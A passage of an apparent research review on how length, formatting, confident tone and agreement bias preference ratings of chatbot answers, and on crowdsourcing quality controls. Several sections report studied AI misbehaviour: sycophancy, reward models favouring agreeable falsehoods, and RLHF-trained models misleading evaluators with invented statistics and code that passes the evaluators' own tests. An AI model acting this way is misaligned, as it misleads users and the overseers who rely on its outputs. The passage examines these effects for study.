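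Length is much weaker evidence of ability in a chatbot answer than in a student essay. An essay grader usually judges the writer, and a student who writes three good pages in an hour has shown an ability that a student who writes half a page has not. A chatbot can write three pages as easily as one. The reader of a chatbot answer also wants to use it, and extra text takes longer to read.

The Wikipedia article ratings that Kittur and colleagues crowdsourced are a closer match in some respects, because paid strangers judged whole texts on unfamiliar subjects. The redesigned task had workers count references, images and sections, which checked their effort but also drew their attention to surface cues. If good articles tend to have more references, a worker could have come close to the Wikipedia administrators' ratings by relying on those counts. The study used 14 existing articles and did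 not vary their visible features independently of their quality. Each worker also scored one article at a time, whereas a rater comparing two chatbot answers sees the difference in length directly.

### When favoring length is a mistake

Longer answers sometimes contain more of what the person asked for. Five paragraphs are probably better than one sentence for someone who wants a history of the Suez Canal. But if the person asked only when the canal opened, a list of its engineers adds nothing useful, and a longer answer that gets the year wrong is worse than a short one that gets it right. A rater who prefers the longer answer is making a mistake if they would drop that preference on learning that the extra words contained nothing the person wanted.

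By this standard, bold text and lists can be legitimate even though they add no content, because they may make an answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 103 studies of teaching materials, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply the material. Choosing between two answers is a different task from learning, but these signals may also help a reader find one fact in a long reply. Zilinskas and colleagues also found that correcting model rankings for presentation did not bring the rankings closer to results on capability tests, although one might expect it to if presentation were only a distraction. However, the comparisons covered few models and were too uncertain to rule out an improvement.

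The strongest concern is about training more than individual choices. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model can change its formatting more easily than improve its content. Even if long answers are better on average when raters compare them, a model rewarded for length can learn to add words without adding information. The correlation ρ then falls, and raters who still rely on length will make more mistakes than before.

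To separate a preference for information from a preference for length, an experimenter could vary the two independently and produce four versions of each answer:

| | Original claims | Original claims plus others the person would want |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Original | Dense |
| Long | Padded | Detailed |

People not involved in the rating would first confirm that the original and padded versions contain the same claims, that the dense and detailed versions contain the same claims as each other, and that the added claims are correct and relevant. Raters would then compare the versions in pairs. Choosing the padded version over the original shows a preference for length alone, and choosing the dense version over the original shows a preference for information.

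Suppose the padded version beats the original 55% of the time and the dense version beats the original 65% of the time. The formula for attention and cues then gives an effect of ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 for length and ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 for information. If raters compare the two versions directly, the padded one should win about 40% of the time, since σ(0.20 − 0.62) ≈ 0.40. A much higher figure would mean that the two effects don't simply add, because raters rely more on length when the better answer is harder to identify.

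Randomly assigning raters different amounts of time would help explain any preference for padded responses. If the preference disappeared when raters had time to read everything, they were probably using length as a shortcut. If it persisted, they might prefer a fuller style or still be mistaking length for information. To distinguish these, the experimenter could tell raters that the two versions make the same claims and ask them to choose again.

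Zilinskas and colleagues propose a similar experiment for formatting, in which a site would randomly add or remove headings and bold text while keeping the words the same. They predict that this will affect votes cast after a single turn more than votes cast after several. They also suggest recording how long people look at each answer and how far they scroll, which could show whether formatting helps people find the relevant part of an answer or leads them to stop reading before they reach it.

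## Confident and agreeable answers

A rater can tell how confident an answer sounds, and whether it agrees with the user, without checking whether it is correct. The main experiments on these two cues used language models and preference data from 2022 to 2024. Newer studies support the finding about confident answers, but suggest that raters' preference for agreement is weaker, and more often justified, than the early work implied.

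### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Hosking and colleagues tested which faults lower an overall rating. They collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets.

One group of crowd workers checked each response for ten errors: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, overstepping a chatbot's role (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring the requested format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The error checkers also gave overall scores, which followed the errors more closely than the separate group's scores did. Looking for faults seems to have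 changed what the checkers valued, although a bad first impression could also have affected both their error checks and their scores.

The researchers then predicted the separate group's quality scores from the error marks, using a form of regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten errors had a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The other four errors were also the rarest, so the data can't show whether raters would mind them.

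The low weight on factual errors could mean that the people scoring quality didn't check facts or didn't care about them. It could also reflect mistakes in the error marks, which came from crowd workers too. If these checkers missed many factual errors, the regression treated many wrong answers as correct, which would make factual errors look less important than they were. The researchers' second experiment suggests that the checkers missed most of them.

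### Confident and hesitant versions

For that experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new answers. Some came from models with a hidden instruction to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable, and others from models told to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two more instructions asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for technical language. Raters saw only the answers. The researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

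| Hidden instruction | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters underreported errors in every group, by far the least for cautious answers and the most for authoritative ones. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language had little effect on the error rate that raters reported, so they weren't simply trusting anything that sounded educated.

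The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the 300 answers were divided among five groups, so each percentage is based on roughly 6 to 15 errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased.

Most raters were paying attention. In the first experiment, some pairs included an answer that the same model had written for a different request, and raters scored that answer lower more than 97% of the time. But raters can spot a description of the wrong product at a glance, so this check, like the sailboat question in the Visual Genome experiment, can't show whether they verified anything.

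### Why tone can replace checking

Hosking and colleagues told the error checkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They paid 60 pence per pair of answers, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time the checker had to read the request and two answers, look for at least seven kinds of error in each, and give each a quality score. At £13 an hour, an extra minute of searching cost the checker about 22 pence, more than a third of the fee, whereas they could notice an answer's tone just by reading it.

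In the canal example, one answer might read "the canal opened in 1859, a triumph of engineering", and another "it was probably 1869". A rater who knows the date or looks it up will choose the second. Other raters can judge only by tone, which favors the first answer even though its date is wrong.

First impressions can also affect how raters judge specific faults. Raters marked the mismatched answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the answers that fitted the request. Neither fault depends on the request, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of it. Some raters may still have taken "incorrect" to mean incorrect for this product, but that would not explain why they marked more answers as self-contradictory. The researchers suspect that raters decided early that an answer was bad and then expected it to contain errors. This would be another halo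 effect. A confident opening could have the opposite effect and lead raters to miss later errors.

Tone is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, so there was some reason to distrust them, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time. Someone choosing between a random right answer and a random wrong one by how sure each sounded would pick the right one 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

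The models rarely gave any warning, even when they had to guess what a question referred to. Of 471 attempts to answer questions with missing context, only 27 first stated an assumption or noted the gap. Training can make tone even less informative. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized a model for long answers in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

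### Does a confident tone cause higher scores?

In the answers that Hosking and colleagues studied, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity correlated with quality at 0.53. Assertiveness and quality were rated by different people, so one person's general impression can't explain the link between them. But the correlation doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the quality scores, because a good answer may also sound more assertive. The rating question makes this more likely, since it asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a correct, well-argued answer is usually more persuasive.

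The hidden instructions were meant to settle the direction of causation, and cautious answers did get the lowest quality scores. But the cautious instruction changed more than tone, raising refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. A rater who gave this answer a low score was probably judging its content correctly.

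The researchers also found that, at the same level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, because the models differed in many other ways. The comparison also shows that an answer can score well without sounding especially sure.

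Adding hedges to an AI's statements is a more direct test of tone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to accept statements from an AI partner. When the researchers hedged every incorrect statement and none of the correct ones, acceptance of incorrect statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones fell only from 79% to 74%. This is good evidence that tone affects what people believe, though the participants were collaborating with the AI rather than comparing finished answers.

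The benefit depended on which statements the AI hedged. In another condition, the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct statements. Acceptance dropped by about 16 points for the wrong statements it hedged and 18 points for correct statements overall. Neither drop was statistically significant, but there was no sign that these hedges helped people tell correct statements from wrong ones.

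AI judges can also favor confidence. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven language models score hedged and confident versions of job-interview answers. All seven scored the hedged versions lower on average, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. One hedged answer said Big-O notation describes "mainly" the worst-case complexity of an algorithm, and the confident version dropped the word. Programmers use the notation for other cases too, so the hedge made the answer more accurate. Some pairs also differed slightly in content, which may explain part of the gap.

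### Cautious phrases and a cautious manner

Chen and colleagues found that caution phrases had almost no association with ratings in the PRISM data. The apparent conflict with the results above may come from their list of phrases, which contained safety language such as "consult a", "risk" and "harmful" rather than expressions of doubt such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure". An answer can use safety language without expressing doubt, for example by stating a wrong date with complete confidence while advising the user to consult a professional.

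The two studies also held different things constant. The PRISM analysis controlled for length, refusal language and the model, so it estimated the effect of adding a few more such phrases to an otherwise similar answer. In the other study, the hidden instructions changed how a model answered overall, including whether it would answer at all. Raters could ignore a routine safety warning and still dislike an answer that sounds as if the model doesn't know the subject.

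Counting hedging words would not fully solve the problem, because the same words can serve different purposes. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a scoring guide for respectful disagreement that gives credit for phrases like "I think" and "it depends", on the grounds that they make the other person less inclined to argue. The same phrase may suggest ignorance in a factual answer and tact in a reply about a family quarrel. If raters penalize it in the first case and reward it in the second, its average effect could be near zero even though it affects ratings in both.

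### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human preferences contribute to it. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted an equation like the formula for attention and cues, but with a separate term for each feature.

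Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Moving from 50% to 56% corresponds to b = 0.24 in the formula, about half the value in the invented canal example. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. But GPT-4 judged truthfulness, so if it rated false answers as truthful because they were confident or agreeable, the analysis would not have held truth constant.

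The researchers also ran an experiment in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, such as that sound can travel through a vacuum or that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States. Crowd workers chose between an answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize.

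The test was demanding because the workers had no internet access and the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each agreeing answer. The workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. Their choices suggest that a well-written falsehood can persuade people who can't check it, even when it doesn't flatter them.

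The reward model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It preferred the agreeing answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

Agreement is often the right response, however, and counting it as a fault whenever it appears exaggerates the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to assess both whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. On a test of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices among four answers by people in five countries. The gap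 in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
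| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, as it should be. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

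Chatbot Arena is an exception. Its largest gap in the table is for invalid claims about morality and relationships, where the user most needed to hear a different view. The gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Arena visitors vote on replies to their own messages, so someone who has just described a quarrel may prefer the answer that takes their side, while a rater recruited to judge other people's conversations might not. But the datasets also contain different claims and answers from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who is judging.

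Sycophancy may also come from sources other than preferences. Before RLHF, developers usually train a model on example answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how closely training data matched a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy, and found that preference data did not match it consistently better than example answers. Preference data was the closer match for only one of the models studied, OLMo 3. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began.

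### Wrong answers that survive a timed check

Raters who try hard to find errors can still miss them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval made a model's wrong answers harder to detect. They used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.

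The researchers hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, to check the arguments, and 10 students with Python experience to check the programs. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten minutes per program. Participants earned more for correct verdicts, and the programmers could write and run their own tests.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, once with a reward model fitted to untimed ratings of similar arguments and once with one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human check by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which:

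| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the answers were hardly more correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up being wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance.

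Lower effort doesn't explain the change, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The wrong answers had become more convincing. One argument about open-access publishing included invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of them, but its error was easier to find because the code was clearer.

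In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how much of this came from RLHF itself. They reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to exploiting flaws in the reward. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general idea that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

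The critique is more about how the misleading answers arose than how people judged them. The evaluators approved many wrong answers, so the results are still useful evidence that motivated people can miss errors under time pressure. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such answers, and they provide little evidence about today's far larger models.

More time would probably have helped the evaluators. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words), which takes around 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, most evaluators could only search for relevant sentences, and a model that supplied quotations, real or invented, did some of that searching for them. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the benchmark's correct answers, so people could settle these questions when they had time to read.

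Raters with tools and expertise can still miss errors. The programmers could run the code, but they approved nearly half of the wrong programs after training because their simple tests missed the faults. Hosking and colleagues' error checkers could search the web but reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found. None of these experiments randomly gave some raters more time or better tools than others, so they can't show how many errors either change would prevent.

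## How crowdsourcing checked its workers and labels

Crowdsourcing requesters could not watch their workers, so they built checks into the work. They mixed in questions with known answers, bought several labels per item, estimated each worker's error rate, and changed the design and timing of tasks. These controls work well against random clicking and workers whose mistakes differ from everyone else's, but much less well against a shortcut that most workers share, such as choosing the longer answer.

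### What a failed gold question has to cost

Gold questions discourage shortcuts only if failing them costs the rater enough. In an invented example, a requester pays 20 cents per preference comparison. A careful rater spends 120 seconds on each and earns $6 an hour. A hasty rater always picks the longer answer, spends 30 seconds on each and earns $24 an hour. If 5% of comparisons are gold questions, the hasty rater sees six among the 120 completed each hour. The rater fails three of them if the shorter answer is correct in half. Each failure must then cost the rater at least $6 to cancel the extra $18 an hour.

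Refusing to pay for the failed item costs the rater only 20 cents. To remove the hasty rater's advantage, the requester would have to reject 30 items per failure or block the rater from future work worth at least $6. If careful raters fail one gold question in ten, the required penalty rises to $6.32. Careful and hasty raters then both earn about $5.05 an hour, so careful raters who can earn more elsewhere may leave.

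Making 10% of the items gold would halve the required penalty, but the requester would spend a tenth of the budget on answers it already had. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing prices. The rule sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, which gives 10 for 100 labels and 100 for 10,000.

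The choice of gold questions can matter more than their number. If the longer answer is right in 90% of them, the hasty rater fails only 0.6 an hour, so each failure must cost $30. A gold set drawn from ordinary comparisons could easily have this problem, because longer answers are often better. Questions like the canal example, where the longer answer is wrong, are the best test for raters who simply pick the longer one. Very easy questions, like the sailboat one in the Visual Genome experiment, mainly catch people who aren't looking at all.

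Workers can also learn to spot the checks. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that when the pool of gold questions is small, the questions repeat and workers flag them. *An Analysis of Crowdsourcing Data Quality over Time* (2023) reports that Mechanical Turk workers became more aware of reliability checks over the years. A worker who recognizes the gold questions can answer those carefully and rush through the rest.

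### Blocking workers and paying by quality

On Bing's platform, a task's owner can block raters who miss too many gold questions or disagree too often with their peers. Thomas and colleagues point out that some of these raters may still be learning the task. Owners know their tasks so well that they can underestimate the difficulty and set too high a standard. The researchers suggest offering training to raters who do badly.

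When there are few gold questions, luck also affects who passes. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a rater who is right 70% of the time passes 38% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time fails 7% of the time.

Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, objects to pass marks because they give good workers no reason to do better than pass and exclude weaker workers whose labels are still useful. Ipeirotis proposes paying full price to workers who meet the required quality and less to the others, depending on how many of them it takes to reach that quality together. For example, matching one worker who is right 85% of the time takes a majority vote of 11 independent workers who are right 65% of the time, so each would get less than 2 cents for a 20-cent item.

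Good workers may not need the extra incentive. In the threshold experiment by Hata and colleagues, good workers scored well above the lower pass mark, at least on easy questions. Because early accuracy predicted later accuracy, Hata and colleagues suggest giving fewer gold questions to workers who have proved reliable. That would save money, but a requester who stopped testing entirely could miss someone like the CIFAR-10H worker whose work got worse after about 120 nearly perfect labels.

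Ipeirotis also tried non-monetary penalties. Workers who gave bad answers had to wait for images to load or got error messages, while those who gave good answers got more varied work. Most of the workers Ipeirotis calls spammers soon left, but 15% started submitting good work. Ipeirotis gives no comparison group, so some of them might have improved without the penalties. The delays had no effect on automated programs.

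### Showing workers their mistakes

Workers usually can't tell a gold question from an ordinary item. With visible gold, they see the correct answer as soon as they respond. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs contained between 1 and 14 faces, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers scored each face by how closely the worker's box overlapped the correct one, with zero for a missed face, and compared several ways of improving the work:

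| Version of the task | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 73.7 |
| Visible gold | 75.5 |
| Pay based on the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low base pay with a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 |
| Work split into units of up to three faces, marked beforehand by workers | 71.7 |
| The same, but with faces marked from the answer key | 67.5 |
| Workers adding to each other's boxes | 55.6 |

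Only visible gold improved on the ordinary task, by 1.8 points. The difference was statistically significant, but the ordinary task had just 24 workers and each version used different workers, so part of the gain may reflect who took part. A later version combined tests at the start with regular tests, added warnings and bonuses based on the results, and raised accuracy by 7.5% over the ordinary task.

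The bonus for each correct box probably failed because the guaranteed pay was so low. The researchers suspect that workers didn't want to do a lot of extra work for uncertain pay. The failure is therefore weak evidence against bonuses in general, especially since the later version also paid bonuses and got better work.

Workers can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Le and others on relevance labels, in which workers did best when the visible gold contained equal numbers of each label. In preference comparisons, if the longer answer were usually correct in the visible gold, raters could learn to choose by length.

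### When several labels help

Redundancy, or collecting several labels per item, became popular partly because crowd labels were cheap. Ipeirotis describes a project in which people sorted websites by whether they were suitable for children. A student intern could sort 200 sites an hour for $15, while Mechanical Turk workers sorted 2,500 an hour for $12. At those prices, 15 crowd labels cost less than one from the intern.

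The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. If each rater is right 60% of the time and errs independently, a vote of five raters is right 68% of the time and a vote of 25 about 85%. If each rater instead picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the majority picks it 68% of the time with five raters and about 85% with 25. As in the canal example, voting reduces independent errors but strengthens a shared tendency. The labels become more accurate when the longer answer is better and less accurate when it is worse.

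More votes per item also mean fewer items for the same money. For training a classifier, Ipeirotis recommends one label per item if workers are right at least 85% of the time, and several if they are right only 60% to 70% of the time. A requester can also buy extra labels only where the existing ones conflict, for example on an item with three votes each way but not on one with six identical votes. This is sensible when raters make independent errors, but if the same padded answer misled all six raters, the item would get no extra labels.

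Checking workers against the majority can catch careless ones, but it can also flag people with an unusual opinion. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that any definition of a spammer will include some raters and leave out others, and that filtering out spammers distorts the distribution of labels. As with removing inconsistent raters, the distortion matters most for questions of preference, where a minority view may be sincere.

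### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote counts all raters equally, even though some are much more reliable than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Dawid and Skene were studying errors in patient records, and crowdsourcing researchers later adopted their method.

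It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true category. Ipeirotis shows the matrix of a Mechanical Turk worker who labeled nearly every website as suitable for a general audience:

| True category | Labeled "general" | Labeled "pornographic" |
|---|---|---|
| General | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Pornographic | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The two rows are almost the same, so this worker's label reveals almost nothing about the site.

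To estimate each rater's confusion matrix, a program first treats the majority vote as the correct label for each item. It compares each rater's labels with these to estimate the matrices. It then uses the matrices to re-estimate the correct labels, giving more influence to raters whose labels are more informative. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

To see how the matrices change the result, suppose 85% of sites are general and 15% are pornographic. Three raters call everything general, and two good raters are right 80% of the time for either category. On one site, the three say "general" and the two say "pornographic". A majority vote would label the site general. Once the program knows the matrices, it multiplies each category's share of sites by the probability of every rater's label:

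general: 0.85 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.034

pornographic: 0.15 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.096

The probability that the site is pornographic is 0.096 / (0.034 + 0.096), or 74%. The three uninformative votes multiply both lines by 1, so they have no effect.

But the program has to estimate the matrices first. If the same five people labeled every site, the majority vote would always be "general", and the program would classify no sites as pornographic. It needs enough good raters on enough items for the initial majority to be right reasonably often.

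*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that methods based on confusion matrices, despite their extra complexity, were less accurate than majority voting on average across datasets. It also notes that requesters usually collect at least five labels per item and screen their workers, which makes a simple vote hard to improve on. Another likely reason is that confusion matrices need a lot of data. With four categories, the program must estimate 12 numbers for each rater, and someone who labels 40 sites may see only two from a rare category.

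### Correctable bias and real error

A rater can make many errors and still provide useful information. Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, distinguish biases that a requester can correct from errors that it can't. They argue that earlier methods misjudged workers by mixing the two.

Ipeirotis's later talk gives an example in which 85% of sites are suitable for a general audience and 5% each are "parental guidance", "restricted" and "pornographic". The head of AdSafe, a company involved in the project, was much stricter than the official categories, labeling 80% of the general sites "parental guidance" and all the parental-guidance sites "restricted", but got the other two categories right. As a result, 73% of this person's labels were wrong. Someone who marked every site "general" without looking would be wrong only 15% of the time.

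The strict rater's labels are much more useful, because a requester who knows the pattern can translate them. A label of "general" or "parental guidance" always means the site is general, and "pornographic" always means pornographic. Only "restricted" is ambiguous, because the site is equally likely to belong in "parental guidance" or "restricted".

To turn this into a score, Ipeirotis and colleagues first convert each label into the probabilities p of the true categories. If all mistakes are equally bad, the expected cost of a label is:

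cost = 1 − (the sum of p² over all categories)

The cost is 0 when the label identifies one category with certainty and 0.5 when two categories are equally likely. The quality score compares a worker's average cost with that of a spammer, whose labels contain no information:

quality = 1 − (worker's cost / spammer's cost)

In the example, 10% of the strict rater's labels are "restricted", so the average cost is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The spammer's average cost is 1 − (0.85² + 3 × 0.05²) = 0.27. The strict rater therefore scores 0.81 and the spammer 0, although the spammer gives far fewer wrong labels.

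In a preference task, this method could correct for a rater who often chooses the left-hand answer. That rater's right-hand choices would be stronger evidence than their left-hand choices, and the matrix would show how much stronger.

### When raters share the bias

Correcting a bias requires a standard without that bias. In another invented case, five raters compare many pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 70% of the pairs. Three raters always choose the longer answer. The other two read carefully and are right 90% of the time. The majority picks the longer answer every time, so it is right in 70% of the pairs.

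A program using Dawid and Skene's method would start from those majority labels. The three raters who follow length would look perfect against those labels. The careful raters choose the longer answer in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the pairs, so they would appear only 66% accurate. The program would then wrongly give more weight to the raters who follow length, and repeating the steps would not change its estimates. The correction proposed by Ipeirotis and colleagues wouldn't help either, because the three raters' matrices show no bias to correct.

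Even if only one rater chooses by length, the matrix may not reveal it, because it can show only biases that correspond to its categories. If the categories are "left" and "right" and the answers are placed randomly, a rater who always picks the longer answer is right about 70% of the time on either side. That rater's matrix looks the same as the matrix of a rater who makes random mistakes 30% of the time. To see the difference, the analyst would have to already suspect length and relabel the choices as "longer" and "shorter".

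A weaker shared bias can leave an ambiguous pattern in the votes. For example, raters might choose the longer answer 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. With many votes per pair, a program could separate these two groups, but it could not determine whether the longer answers in the 60% group were worse or only slightly better, because both could produce the same votes.

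Gold questions can provide the missing standard if people who know the subject have checked the answers and the set includes enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Ipeirotis's software accepts trusted labels alongside those from the crowd. Trusted labels that come from the same kind of quick judgment will contain the same bias.

### Breaks and smaller tasks

Other controls try to prevent poor judgments instead of detecting them. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested whether short breaks help workers who face at least an hour of repetitive work. They recruited 270 workers on Mechanical Turk, 30 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. During the work, some got a comic to read, some got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, and the rest got no break. The researchers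 kept pay equal across conditions and measured accuracy with gold questions.

The main result was how much work people chose to do. Converting the published regression estimates into ratios gives these figures, compared with no break:

| Task | Comic | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times as much | 3.0 times as much |
| Deciding whether to merge database entries | 2.8 times as much | 1.3 times as much (not significant) |
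| Identifying the subject of an image | 1.5 times as much (not significant) | 0.5 times as much |

Breaks helped most when the task involved reading and thinking. In the image task, where judgments were quick and easy, the game seems to have driven people away. The researchers think it distracted them from the work.

Neither accuracy nor working time changed significantly. The experiment is good evidence that a suitable break can keep volunteers working longer, but it doesn't show that breaks reduce errors from fatigue. With 30 people per group, it could have missed a modest improvement. Breaks may also have kept tired workers who would otherwise have left, which could hide a benefit to individual workers. For raters who must finish a quota, the effect on accuracy matters more than the effect on how long they stay.

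Smaller tasks don't reliably solve the problem either. In the face-labeling experiment, dividing the work into units of up to three faces kept the time per face steady, but average task time rose from 183 seconds to 614 in one version and 558 in the other, and accuracy did not improve. Kittur and colleagues redesigned the Wikipedia rating task for a different reason, to discourage fake answers.

### Session limits, sides and timing

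Thomas and colleagues recommend several changes to the schedule and layout of work, based on the effects they measured at Bing. They did not test these changes, and they ask anyone who adopts them to measure and report how well they work.

To limit fatigue, they suggest capping the number of items a rater labels in a session or a day. A cap prevents the longest sessions, but it does nothing about a rater who makes little effort from the first item. It may not limit total working time either, because a rater who reaches the cap on one job could switch to another. More than half of Bing's raters worked on more than one kind of job within a typical 12-minute window.

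To reduce anchoring, they suggest mixing search queries in one session so that consecutive pages are clearly different. This may make raters less consistent, because Scholer and colleagues found that raters were more consistent when they had seen similar documents between two copies of the same one. A requester could test both arrangements by repeating a few items in each.

For side-by-side comparisons, each system should appear on the left and on the right equally often. Assigning sides at random achieves this only approximately. If one system appeared on the left in 60 of 100 comparisons, a bias toward the left as strong as that of Bing's novice raters would give it an expected 51.4% of the choices against an equally good system. Showing each system 50 times on each side removes that advantage. It doesn't correct for any preference raters have for length or formatting, because those features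 stay with an answer on either side.

Releasing the work for all systems at the same time protects against changes in raters' mood, time of day and day of the week. Raters who are strict on Monday morning are then strict with every system. This is difficult when a new system returns pages that nobody has labeled, because the requester has to collect those labels on a later day than the old system's labels.

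A requester can overlap batches to measure how much difference the delay makes, for example by including 200 of Monday's pages in Thursday's batch and comparing the two sets of scores. If the repeated pages score two points lower on average on Thursday, the new pages probably received lower scores too. Such a small shift is hard to measure, though. If the difference between two scores for the same page has a standard deviation of about 20 points, the average difference over 200 pages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Reducing this to half a point would take about 1,600 repeated pages.

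Thomas and colleagues also suggest adjusting for differences between raters, for example by subtracting each rater's average score. This corrects for strictness if the raters received similar pages. If every rater gives longer pages an extra five points, the adjustment leaves that advantage in place, because it removes only differences between raters.

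## How language-model developers select and check raters

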